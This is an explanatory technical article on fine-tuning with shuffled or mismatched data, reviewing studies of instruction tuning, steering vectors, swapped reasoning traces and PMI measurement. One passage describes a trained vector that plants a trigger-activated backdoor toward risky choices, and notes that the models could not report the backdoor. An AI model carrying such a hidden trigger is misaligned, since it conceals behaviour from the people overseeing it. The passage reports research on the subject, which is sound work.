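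| Non-answers multiplied by 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| Non-answers eliminated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Prompt ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |

Eliminating non-answers achieves 93% of the possible reduction in loss without changing the 4:1 odds. Only the last 0.22 of the reduction requires the model to stop using the prompt.

The odds also change slowly at first, because the two answers' scores rise at nearly the same rate. Each update changes a response's score (its log-probability before rescaling) in proportion to its frequency in the data minus its current probability. At the start, this difference is +0.46 for the recipe, +0.49 for the capital and −0.95 for the non-answer. By the second row of the table, it is −0.17, +0.33 and −0.16, so training now lowers the right answer's score and raises the wrong one's, and it continues until the odds reach 1:1. The log-odds shrink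 at a rate proportional to the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which grows from 0.03 at the start to 0.50 by the second row. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so it won't follow this path exactly.

As a comparison, *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) trained a model on medical reports with randomised text instructions. The model tended to ignore its instructions and keep to the format of the reports. It still used the image, which, unlike the instruction, helped predict the report.

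### Three hand-written rules

If r(y) can be simple, a person should be able to write one by hand. Hewitt and colleagues wrote one for Llama-2-7B. Their adapter uses three rules to give every token a score, and a score of s multiplies the token's probability by eˢ before rescaling. The base model's weights don't change. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with its counterpart trained on matched pairs, about ten times the base model's share.

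| Rule | Effect | Win rate without this rule |
|---|---|---|
| End the response | Raises the score of the end marker steadily, at a rate of 15 per 250 tokens | 10.4% |
| Avoid repetition | Subtracts 1.5 from any token already used | 14.3% |
| Adjust 15 tokens | Adds or subtracts a fixed amount at every step | 16.3% |

None of the 15 tokens could help a model tell a recipe from a capital city. The adapter penalises angle brackets and other pieces of the chat template, which the base model tends to repeat. It also penalises words such as *I*, *We* and *should*, with which the base model often began a mistaken refusal. The penalty for *I* is 5, which divides the word's probability by about 150 before rescaling. Bullet points, heading marks, line breaks and the exclamation mark get a small bonus.

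The adapter's win rate is only a little over half that of response-only training, so it is no substitute for training. Hewitt's group printed three sample answers and considered only one, on how to play kickball, really good. They also adjusted the rules by hand until the rules worked on a small set of trial instructions. But the experiment shows that three crude changes can get a base model to answer, and that each one contributes.

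It departs from the formula in two ways. First, the adapter rescales after every token by an amount that depends on the base model's probabilities at that point, which depend on the prompt. As a result, the odds between two whole responses follow the formula only roughly, although the odds between two possible next words follow it exactly. Second, the repetition rule depends partly on the prompt. The paper describes a penalty on words already in the response, but the code in its appendix starts collecting words at the beginning of the user's turn, so the rule also penalises words in the instruction. This discourages the model from echoing the question, a common failing of base models, and may account for some of the rule's benefit.

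### Fine-tuning on a single task

Hewitt's group also tried training data that suit almost no answers, unlike the adapter's rules, which suit almost any. They fine-tuned base models on matched pairs from one narrow task at a time and tested them on the same general instructions as before.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
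| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems, from their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes, from the names of dishes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games, from the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Four of the five tasks produced a rough general assistant. When asked how US states got their names, a model trained only on recipes began with a hyphen, as every recipe in the data does, and then listed states and the origins of their names.

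The formula suggests why the model didn't write a recipe. Suppose the base model's odds against answering that question with a recipe are a million to one. If fine-tuning made recipes a thousand times more likely, the odds against one would still be a thousand to one. The training also favours habits that recipes share with ordinary answers, such as starting at once and stopping at the end, and the question doesn't make those habits unlikely.

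Models trained on chess were the exception and replied to nearly everything with a chess game. The group suspects this is partly because games begin so predictably. Most start with one of a few moves, such as "1. e4", so training raises the probability of the same few tokens in example after example, whereas the first lines of poems differ. Recipes also share an opening, a hyphen, but a hyphen can introduce a list of anything. Once a model has written "1. e4", almost the only plausible continuation is more chess, and the base model's tendency to continue the text so far then works against answering the user's question.

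The chess prompts may also have contributed. Two players' ratings reveal very little about the moves they will make, so a model can predict the moves almost as well if it ignores the prompt. This makes the chess pairs close to shuffled ones, even though they are correctly matched.

For the model trained on mathematics, the group measured how much the training style spread. They used the similarity of embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to compare each LIMA instruction with the mathematics problems, and did the same for the model's responses. On instructions that closely resembled the training problems, the model used their style of working and their notation. On most others it wrote ordinary prose but still ended with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the training solutions mark the final answer.

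Fine-tuning could produce both results by multiplying the odds of mathematical working by the same factor for every prompt. Suppose that factor is 50. On a word problem, where the odds might start at 1:2, they become 25:1. On a question about kickball, they might go from 1:10,000 to 1:200, and a reader would see no change. But a factor that is larger for prompts similar to the training data would produce the same results. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure how much fine-tuning changes the odds between one fixed pair of responses across many different prompts.

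### Replacing fine-tuning with a constant vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for a constant change inside the network in models that learn more from fine-tuning than the examples state. In one task, they trained a model to pick the risky option in made-up scenarios that don't label which option is risky, and afterwards the model could identify itself as a risk-taker. In other tasks, a model works out which city a code name refers to from its distances to other places, or which function produced a set of numbers.

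Wang's group fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on a single layer and recorded what the adapter added to the model's internal state at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. Nearly all the additions lay along one line, but a LoRA adapter can vary how much it adds from token to token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) explains that a rank-1 adapter is a fixed direction with a weight that depends on the input. To test whether this variation mattered, the group replaced the adapter with a constant vector.

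Vectors extracted from the adapter worked, though less reliably than the adapter itself. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks. In the city and function tasks, the group added the same vector each time, but only where the code name appeared.

Their most surprising result came from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model's behaviour. The training data called for risky choices when the trigger was in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They trained a single vector, added at the last token of every prompt whether or not the trigger was present, and the model then followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. So a change that is the same for every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt.

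This is possible because later layers process the sum of the vector and whatever the prompt has contributed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that this token picks up information from the trigger when the prompt contains one. In support of this, they found that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's attention queries (which select the earlier tokens to read) at that token in every layer.

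They call the evidence for the attention mechanism preliminary. The models also failed the real test of the backdoor task, which was to report that they had a backdoor, and scored below the original model. LoRA failed too, so the result doesn't show whether a constant vector is too simple for such tasks.

A constant vector amounts to a fixed factor on words only at the last layer, where the only remaining step is the conversion into token scores. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such a vector by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed over half of the gap between the untrained model and full training. Its main effect was to make the response begin with the word *To*. Appending *To* to each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. As with chess, the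 first word strongly influenced everything after it, but here it improved the results.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors one layer earlier did better in both models, mostly through the layer's feed-forward network, which can respond differently to different inputs. The fixed factor therefore accounted for a small part of the improvement in Llama and a large part in the other model.

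### Where a fixed factor fails

The formula needs r to depend on the response alone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a close relative of this condition. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. They varied both the number of in-character examples in the prompt and the strength of a vector pushing towards that personality. Their model of the results is

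log-odds of an in-character answer = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the vector, N is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The vector adds the same amount to the log-odds however much evidence the prompt contains, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. Predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, though the group fitted averages over many questions, which could hide differences between individual prompts.

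But the factor applied to a personality rather than a particular word. The in-character answer was *Yes* for half the statements and *No* for the other half, so the same vector made *Yes* more likely after some prompts and less likely after others. The product formula holds here only if y means "the answer this character would give", and recognising that answer requires reading the prompt. Fine-tuning that favours a helpful assistant may work the same way, by acting on a general idea of helpfulness that the base model then translates into different words for each request.

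Even this version does not hold for large changes. Bigelow and colleagues found that their rule fails when the vector is too strong. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors with LoRA and with direct changes to one layer's weights, scaling each up and down. The log-odds between an answer that expresses a concept and one that expresses its opposite changed linearly with strength for small changes, then levelled off for larger ones. With all three methods, the combined probability of the two answers was highest near zero change and fell as the strength grew. Under the formula, favouring one acceptable answer over another need not lower their combined probability, so the drop suggests damage to the model's general ability to produce a valid answer.

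Ordinary matched training departs from the formula in a more useful direction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, tracked the probabilities of different responses while small models trained on 5,000 matched pairs. After a given prompt, the response from another training pair kept getting more likely throughout training, even though it didn't fit the prompt. A general factor on good responses would produce this effect. But the prompt's own response rose faster, so the odds between the two also changed, which a factor on responses alone would not cause on average.

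Some of that movement must be memorisation, since the thesis measured it on training pairs. But the models that An's group trained on matched pairs also followed the details of unfamiliar requests better than its response-only models, so they had become better at choosing between two answers in the same style.

The thesis also argues that training on one pair has more effect on similar prompts, because they share more of the network's internal features. A mathematics example would then raise the probability of mathematical answers most after mathematical questions. If so, the factor is really r(x, y), and r(y) is its average over prompts. This would be a second explanation, besides base odds, for the mathematics-trained model's behaviour.

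r(y) can affect content as well as style. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) traced false statements in fine-tuned models' responses to their training data. Expert reviewers attributed 87% of 1,000 such phrases to the data when training had updated the whole model, but 13.9% of 500 when it had used LoRA. If r(y) favours particular facts and phrases, it makes them more likely even where they don't belong, and the prompt's influence may be too weak to keep them out.

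*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of leakage inside the network. It compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference in internal state still reflected the training topic, and amplifying that difference made models write about topics such as cake baking or risky investments in reply to unrelated requests. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened this constant shift, and broad chat training left little or no trace of it. The evidence that fine-tuning acts like a constant vector therefore comes mostly from narrow tasks and may not apply to the training of a general assistant.

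Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly for assistants in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They trained only the last layer of a Llama 2 base model, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, to imitate Meta's chat version. This reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on tests of toxicity and safety, an average of 78% of its improvement in truthfulness, and 58% in mathematics. The imitation was nearly perfect for roughly the first ten tokens of a response and worse after that.

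One of their examples is about the cost of some pastries. The base model added up the prices per dozen and left out the quantities. With the new last layer, it set out the problem step by step and found the right cost of each item, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. A fixed bonus for certain words could produce the better layout, but it couldn't correct the sum. In principle r(y) could, because the mistake is visible in the response alone, but r(y) would then have to include the ability to do arithmetic.

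## Partly mismatched training data: task descriptions, examples and reasoning

Many training examples have more than two parts. For a classification task, the input may contain a task description and some worked examples as well as the item to classify. A reasoning model trains on a problem, a written chain of reasoning and a final answer. Mismatching one of these parts can show what it adds, but the results are easy to misread because a model can often recover the same information from the other parts.

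### Task definitions reduced to a list of labels

Kung and Peng trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each input contained a definition of the task, worked examples and a new item. In one task, the model is given the beginning and end of a short story and must choose which of two middles makes it implausible. Kung and Peng cut this task's definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-form answers, they deleted the definition.

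Models trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as models with full ones on both classification and free-form tasks. T0, an instruction-tuned model with its own set of tasks, similarly averaged 60.7 with stripped prompts and 61.9 with full ones. LLaMA-7B lost about 3 points on each kind of task.

However, the stripped inputs still contained one or two worked examples, and a model can infer many tasks from those. Removing a definition that repeats what the examples show would do little harm even to a model that understood the definition perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the definitions were mostly redundant, but it can't show whether the models could use them.

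In one task, the full definition helped by repeating a common label rather than through its meaning. The task was to say what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers began with the label *REFERENCE*. The definition used that word eight times and each of the other labels at most once. Models trained with full definitions predicted *REFERENCE* 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the other models. This gave them much more partial credit, though neither group got these answers exactly right.

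Kung and Peng also kept the definitions and replaced the worked example with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. With up to 50 training instances per task, this made almost no difference. At 200 instances per task, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better, so with enough data they did learn something from the correct answers. Neither experiment removed the information in both the definitions and the examples at once.

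Wrong examples did more harm at test time, when they lowered the scores of all the models, including those trained on wrong examples. Such training had evidently not taught these models to ignore examples. The largest drops were in tasks such as analogies, where a model is given the pair soda and *can* and must complete the pair for water.

### What random guessing explains

Training on a single instance of each task raised T5's score from 12.78% to 43%, a gain that the paper's abstract gives as 30%. Picking at random from the allowed labels scores almost as much, 42.6%. The same training raised the share of outputs that were allowed labels from 27% to 97%, so learning to answer with a label accounts for nearly all of the early improvement.

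It doesn't account for all of the later improvement. With 200 instances per task, the model reached 52%, more than nine points above guessing.

A score below the guessing baseline can also mislead, because the model may still choose better than chance when it gives an allowed label. T0 scored only 34.0%, but just 64.6% of its outputs were allowed labels. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that it was right about 53% of the time when it gave an allowed label. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the allowed labels, its score rose to 51.3%, above both random guessing and their own T5 model, which scored 47.1% under the same restriction after training on ten instances per task.

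The strongest evidence that models use task definitions comes from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Kung and Peng first tested it without training it on the benchmark's tasks. With stripped definitions, it lost 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on free-form tasks, where its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8. After Alpaca was trained on the benchmark's tasks, the loss on free-form tasks was only 3 points. Definitions apparently matter most when a model hasn't been trained on similar tasks.

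These results date from 2023 and come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, none trained with human feedback. Kung and Peng also note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility their experiments did not examine.

### Random labels inside a prompt

The idea of using wrong examples came from work on prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 labelled examples before each question and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, with two ways of scoring the answers. Scores fell by at most about 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

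Because some random labels are right by chance, Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With these labels, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text and answers involved, and had already learned how the two were related.

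That works only for tasks a model can recognise. Min and colleagues tested classification and multiple choice, where labels like *positive* and *negative* often reveal the task. The analogies that Kung and Peng's models failed on contain no such clue.

### Instructions with their words out of order

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* usually changed at most a quarter of the words in an instruction, by deleting, replacing, misspelling or moving them. In one experiment, it trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Alpaca instructions with up to all of their words shuffled. The responses and any text accompanying the instructions stayed intact. The tests used normal prompts.

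| Words shuffled in each training instruction | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| None | 60.9 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| 25% | 61.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| 75% | 62.4 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 62.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

The paper suggests that shuffling may push a model towards the core meaning of an instruction. The first two benchmarks give little support for this. The differences are small compared with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points, and normal fine-tuning made the model worse on one benchmark and left it unchanged on the other. Both benchmarks include worked examples in every prompt, so a model can do well on them without having learned to follow instructions.

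TruthfulQA is more informative, because fine-tuning nearly doubled the score there. Fully shuffled instructions produced as large a gain as normal ones, so the model didn't need grammatical instructions to learn whatever raised its score. The study did not train a model on instructions taken from other examples, so the model may still have needed instructions that matched their responses.

### Reasoning taken from another problem

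Swapping the reasoning between training examples removes much more information than shuffling words. Let x be a problem, t the written reasoning (the *trace*) and a the answer. The training loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(t | x) − log p(a | x, t)

If each trace comes from a randomly chosen other problem, x gives no information about t, and t gives none about a. As in shuffled-pair training, the first part is then lowest when the model ignores the problem. The second part is lowest when the model works out the answer from the problem and ignores the trace.

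Swapping the traces leaves each problem paired with its own answer. Swapped traces therefore test whether the content of the reasoning matters, but they can't show that an answer doesn't depend on its prompt. A high score on new problems shows that the answers do depend on the prompts, because a model can't solve an unfamiliar maze without using information about that maze.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters to solve mazes. They trained them from scratch so that pretraining couldn't affect the results. Each problem gave a start, a goal and the walls of a 30-by-30 grid, and the answer was a path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's neighbours to a list of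 candidates. The trace records each of these operations, so a program can check it line by line.

The group trained on 500,000 mazes of one type and tested on five types. Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes have no loops, while Drunkard and SF-style mazes can. Drunkard mazes resemble caves with open chambers. The table gives the percentage of valid paths.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | SF-style |
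|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| SF-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| SF-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They still did about as well as the others on loop-free mazes and far better on Drunkard and SF-style mazes after SF-style training. A second training run gave the same ordering, with 87.8% against 66.3% on Drunkard mazes, and a different random swap gave similar results.

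The largest gap, 95.4% against 62.1%, is also the hardest to interpret, because Valmeekam and colleagues report no SF-style model trained without traces. The irrelevant traces may not have helped at all, and the correct ones may have done harm. A model trained on correct traces has to produce a long search record that fits the given maze, and it often failed. About 31% of the SF-style model's traces were malformed, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped traces. Many responses reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid path. A model that can write any plausible trace has an easier task and is more likely to reach the answer.

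### Partial swaps and reinforcement learning

Irrelevant traces can lower accuracy when only some of the traces are swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0% with three quarters, but with all of them swapped it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correct content.

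Judging by the loss, this may be because a model trained on a mixture has to learn two methods and also judge which one to use for each trace. If all traces are correct, it can rely on the trace for its answer, and if all are swapped, it can rely on the maze alone.

The group then continued training with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct paths and ignoring the content of the traces. Every model improved on its own type of maze, and the ones trained on swapped traces stayed ahead:

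| Model, tested on its own maze type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 |
| SF-style, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| SF-style, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 |

Higher accuracy didn't come with better reasoning. The share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43% in the SF-style model trained on correct traces and stayed close to 98% in the Wilson model.

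Reinforcement learning also reversed the order of the partly swapped models. The one with three quarters of its traces swapped went from worst to best, at 91.2%. The share of its correct paths that came with valid traces fell from 30% to 13%. Irrelevant traces had presumably led to correct paths more often, so rewarding correct paths made such traces more common.

### Where irrelevant reasoning does not help

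In the earlier maze results, swapped traces did much better than no traces, but an experiment on a pretrained model in the same paper's appendix did not reproduce this. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences. On Wilson mazes, training on answers alone gave 99.7% and training with swapped traces gave 98.0%. On Drunkard mazes, answers alone gave 61.5% and swapped traces gave 38.1%.

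Training on swapped traces produced a large gain over the untuned model's 1.3%, so the paper calls these results largely consistent with the main ones. But training without traces produced the same gain, so it must have come from the matched mazes and paths. Correct traces clearly helped on DFS mazes. The paper also notes that Qwen may have been trained on mazes in pretraining, in which case the traces would add little on the easier types.

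In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with school mathematics. Their problems describe chains of quantities, such as the number of organs in each animal and the number of animals in each habitat, and a program can check every step. They trained small networks from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

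| Model and test | Correct traces | No traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Wilson mazes | 79.9 | 10.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson mazes | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DFS mazes | 99.3 | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| Small network, mathematics, up to 15 operations | 100.0 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Small network, mathematics, exactly 15 operations | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |
| Small network, mathematics, 20 operations | 83.3 | 18.0 | 16.5 |

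The 81.7% average depends on easy problems. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten. The model trained without traces solved 58% of the ten-operation problems, so irrelevant reasoning was worse than none there. Results changed little when Puduppully and colleagues took each swapped trace from a problem with the same number of operations.

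They suggest that the amount of step-by-step calculation explains the contrast with mazes. A network can do only so much sequential computation before it produces the next token. A correct trace records intermediate results that later tokens can use, but a trace about another problem has no place for them. Long chains of arithmetic need this storage, whereas a new type of maze changes the layout without enlarging the grid.

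This explains why swapped traces fail on long calculations, but not why they raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% on familiar mazes. The small network may have learned about mazes in general from these traces, since every A* trace lists neighbouring cells and distances, and those facts about the grid are true in any maze. A pretrained model would need this information less, which fits the Qwen3-8B results, as would the mathematics networks, since they trained on about 51 million freshly generated problems. Researchers could test this by training a network first on A* traces and then on mazes with answers alone. None of these papers reports such a run.

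Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the words in the first part of each trace but kept each trace with its own problem. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 19.9% for swapped traces. Neither kind of trace was valid, but the scrambled ones still contained the right names and numbers, and their later sentences were intact. Scrambling the whole trace lowered the score to 4.8%. As with shuffled instructions, much of the useful information survives partial scrambling, but long calculations need their steps in order.

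### Reasoning with errors in it

Experiments on a large pretrained model can show whether these findings hold for ordinary written reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics solutions, with the reasoning damaged in various ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

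| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.2 |
| Correct reasoning | 66.3 |
| Reasoning that leads to wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper's table gives 56.7 for the untuned model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

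Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters, while the content of individual steps has little effect. Their digit experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% unchanged and 7% by chance), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most common digit will therefore write the correct one. Once every digit is random, the correct one is no more common than any other, and the score collapses.

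The condition in the last row is the closest to swapped traces, and its score is well below the score with no reasoning steps. But the borrowed steps came from many problems, so these traces were incoherent as well as irrelevant. Random ordering also destroys coherence, but it lowered the score much less. The 11.6-point difference between the two conditions suggests that it matters whether the steps belong to the problem, even when they make no sense as a sequence.

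Reasoning that reaches a wrong conclusion still addresses the problem it is paired with. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that such reasoning, when written by a stronger model, can be better training data than correct solutions written by people. The paper explains this by suggesting that model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write itself. Paraphrasing the human solutions to make them more like the trained model's own writing improved results.

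Errors in training data harm small models more. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, changed one step in solutions to school mathematics problems and carried the mistake through to the end. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6% of problems after training on clean solutions, but only 13.8% on average when every training solution contained an error.

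Most of these corrupted examples also had wrong answers, so this does not necessarily contradict the maze results. Misra and colleagues compared three combinations. A wrong trace with the right answer, the combination most like a swapped trace, did the least damage. A wrong trace with a matching wrong answer did more, and a correct trace with a wrong answer did the most. In the last combination, the answer fits neither the problem nor the reasoning. When the trace and answer are wrong together, a model can still learn to take its answer from its reasoning, and will be right whenever it reasons correctly.

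Reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem then brought all the models to about 60%, regardless of how badly the earlier data had been corrupted. Without prior fine-tuning, it reached only 35.0%. Eight short examples of nonsense arithmetic, such as a statement that 655 and 115 make 26, raised that to 69.3%.

Those eight examples showed the model where to put its reasoning and its final answer, which matters because the grader accepts only answers in the right format. They can't have taught it mathematics. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. However, the recovery they report also used matched data. The reinforcement learning used the full set of uncorrupted problems and rewarded the right answer to each, which restored the link between problem and answer that the corrupted data had broken.

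## Measuring dependence on the prompt with pointwise mutual information

The experiments so far change the training data and then look at what the models write. A researcher can also measure dependence on the prompt directly, from the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed response. As a formula, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

PMI(x, y) = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

PMI is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A PMI of 3 bits means the prompt makes the response eight times as likely. A PMI of zero means the prompt makes no difference, and a negative PMI means it makes the response less likely. Mutual information is the average PMI.

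In the recipe and capital example, the base model gives a recipe a probability of 0.04 after the recipe request and 0.01 after the capital question. If users send the two prompts equally often, p(recipe) is 0.025 and the right pair has a PMI of log₂(0.04/0.025) = 0.678 bits. Fine-tuning that only suppresses non-answers multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, so the PMI doesn't change.

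| Model | PMI, right pair | PMI, wrong pair | Share of responses that are answers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.678 | −1.322 | 5% | 0.014 |
| Non-answers multiplied by 0.01 | 0.678 | −1.322 | 84% | 0.234 |
| After complete shuffled-pair training | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The tuned model's mutual information is about 17 times the base model's, even though the PMI of each prompt-response pair is unchanged. Mutual information is the average PMI over the responses a model would produce, and 95% of the base model's responses are non-answers with a PMI of zero. Fine-tuning made answers more common without making them depend more on the prompt. A rise in mutual information therefore doesn't prove that tuning taught a model to condition on its prompts. The average PMI over a fixed set of right pairs would have stayed at 0.678 bits.

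PMI is not a perfect guide either. If fine-tuning removes the non-answers and also quadruples the odds of naming a capital, whatever the prompt, the PMI of the right pair rises to 0.84 bits for the recipe and falls to 0.39 for the capital. Comparing four probabilities avoids this:

log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | x₁) − log₂ p(y₁ | x₂) + log₂ p(y₂ | x₂)

Any factor that depends only on the response cancels out, and so does the rescaling after each prompt. The result is 4 bits for the base model and after either kind of tuning, and zero after complete shuffled-pair training. The calculation also doesn't need p(y), the part of PMI that is hard to estimate.

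### Three estimates of p(y)

Researchers have to estimate p(y) because nobody can add up a response's probability over every possible prompt. The simplest method is to run the model with an empty prompt. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Surface Form Competition* and found that the estimates "vary wildly". These models had not learned to produce excerpts of documents without a prompt, and many of the answers to be scored were very rare on the web. The group got better results with a short prompt that indicates only what kind of answer should follow. For example, to score possible reasons why a bar closed, they estimated p(y) as the probability of each reason after the word *because* alone.

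An empty-prompt baseline is especially misleading for comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Response-only training uses an empty prompt in every example, so it directly raises p(y | empty prompt). Suppose it raises a response's log-probability by 120 bits after an empty prompt and by 100 bits after the real one. The measured PMI then falls by 20 bits, which suggests that the model uses its prompts less, although it may only have adapted to the empty input.

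A second method averages the response's probability over a sample of K prompts. This comes closest to the definition, because it uses the same model and the same kind of input throughout. Poole, Ozair and colleagues showed in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that when the responses are drawn from the model itself, the resulting estimate of mutual information is on average too low if the sample includes the response's own prompt and too high if it doesn't.

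The bracket can be wide. With only the two prompts in the example, including both gives the correct 0.678 bits, while leaving out the recipe request gives log₂(0.04/0.01) = 2 bits. For real responses, most of p(y) comes from a few closely related prompts, and a sample of a hundred will probably contain no other request for tiramisu. Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities adds to the error by making the PMI too high, because the average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average.

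The third method trains a second model without prompts. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one copy of a model on inputs with their labels and another on the same labels with empty inputs. They then compare the two on new examples:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ p_with input(y | x) − log₂ p_without input(y | empty)

The average over the data is *V-usable information*, where V is the family of models under test. The idea comes from earlier work and is that information matters only if a model can use it. Encrypting a film review leaves its mutual information with the reviewer's opinion unchanged, because unlimited computation could recover the text, but a small classifier can no longer extract the opinion. If inputs and labels are independent, as in a completely shuffled dataset, V-usable information is zero.

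On three datasets, examples that the model BERT classified correctly scored 2.5 to 3 bits higher than those it got wrong, and some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels. The method also exposed shortcuts, such as 50 words that carried most of the usable information about the label in a dataset for detecting hate speech. *Data Checklist* (2024) later used the same two-model setup, with T5 in place of BERT, as a set of tests for datasets.

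The second model is what response-only training produces, so Hewitt's response-only models could estimate p(y) for LIMA-style answers. But the two models come from separate training runs, and either may fit badly. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, the estimate had dropped to its lowest value by the end because the models had become badly calibrated, though their accuracy had barely declined. Small datasets add further error. V-usable information also measures everything a model can extract from the input after fine-tuning, without separating what it learned during fine-tuning from what it already knew.

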